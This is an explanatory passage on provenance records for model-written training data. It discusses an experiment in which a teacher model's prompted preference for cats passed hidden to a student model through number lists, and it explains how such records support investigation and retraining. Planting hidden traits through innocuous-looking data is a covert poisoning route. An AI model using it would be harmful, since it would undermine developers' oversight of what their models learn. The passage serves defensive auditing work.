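A provenance record lists where each part of a training set came from and what happened to it before training. For the second model in the example with the 6, one line would be enough: "3: output of model 1, trained on 1, 2 and 6." Nobody could recover that information by studying the number 3 alone.

A useful record of model-written text would contain everything in a complete log of a decision, including any hidden instructions in the prompt, plus the filters applied to the text afterwards. In the cat experiment, the instruction to love cats would be the only readable sign that the numbers could pass on that preference. The record would also show whether the teacher and student had the same base model, since hidden transfer is much more likely when they do. A teacher can also pass on a preference that came from its own fine-tuning. The prompt would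 not reveal that preference, so an investigator would need the teacher's training record as well.

Even a complete record shows only what went into the training. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the student that named the cat 87% of the time was trained with a rank-1 LoRA. Another student was trained on the same number of lists by a cat-loving teacher, but with all its weights updated, and it named the cat only 3% of the time. The records for both students would list the same origin for their data.

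Records also can't trace text back past the first undocumented step. A company that buys synthetic text from a supplier may learn which model wrote it, but not what data that model was trained on. Text from the web may be model-written but unlabeled, in which case an accurate record would list the web address and download date but not the model.

Good records make retraining more practical. A developer with a million examples can't retrain a million times, leaving out a different example each time, but if the records sort those examples into twenty sources, twenty training runs can show what happens when each source is missing. The developer may be able to afford that for a fine-tuned model. If leaving out the text from one older model changes the answer, the developer can then investigate that model and its data.
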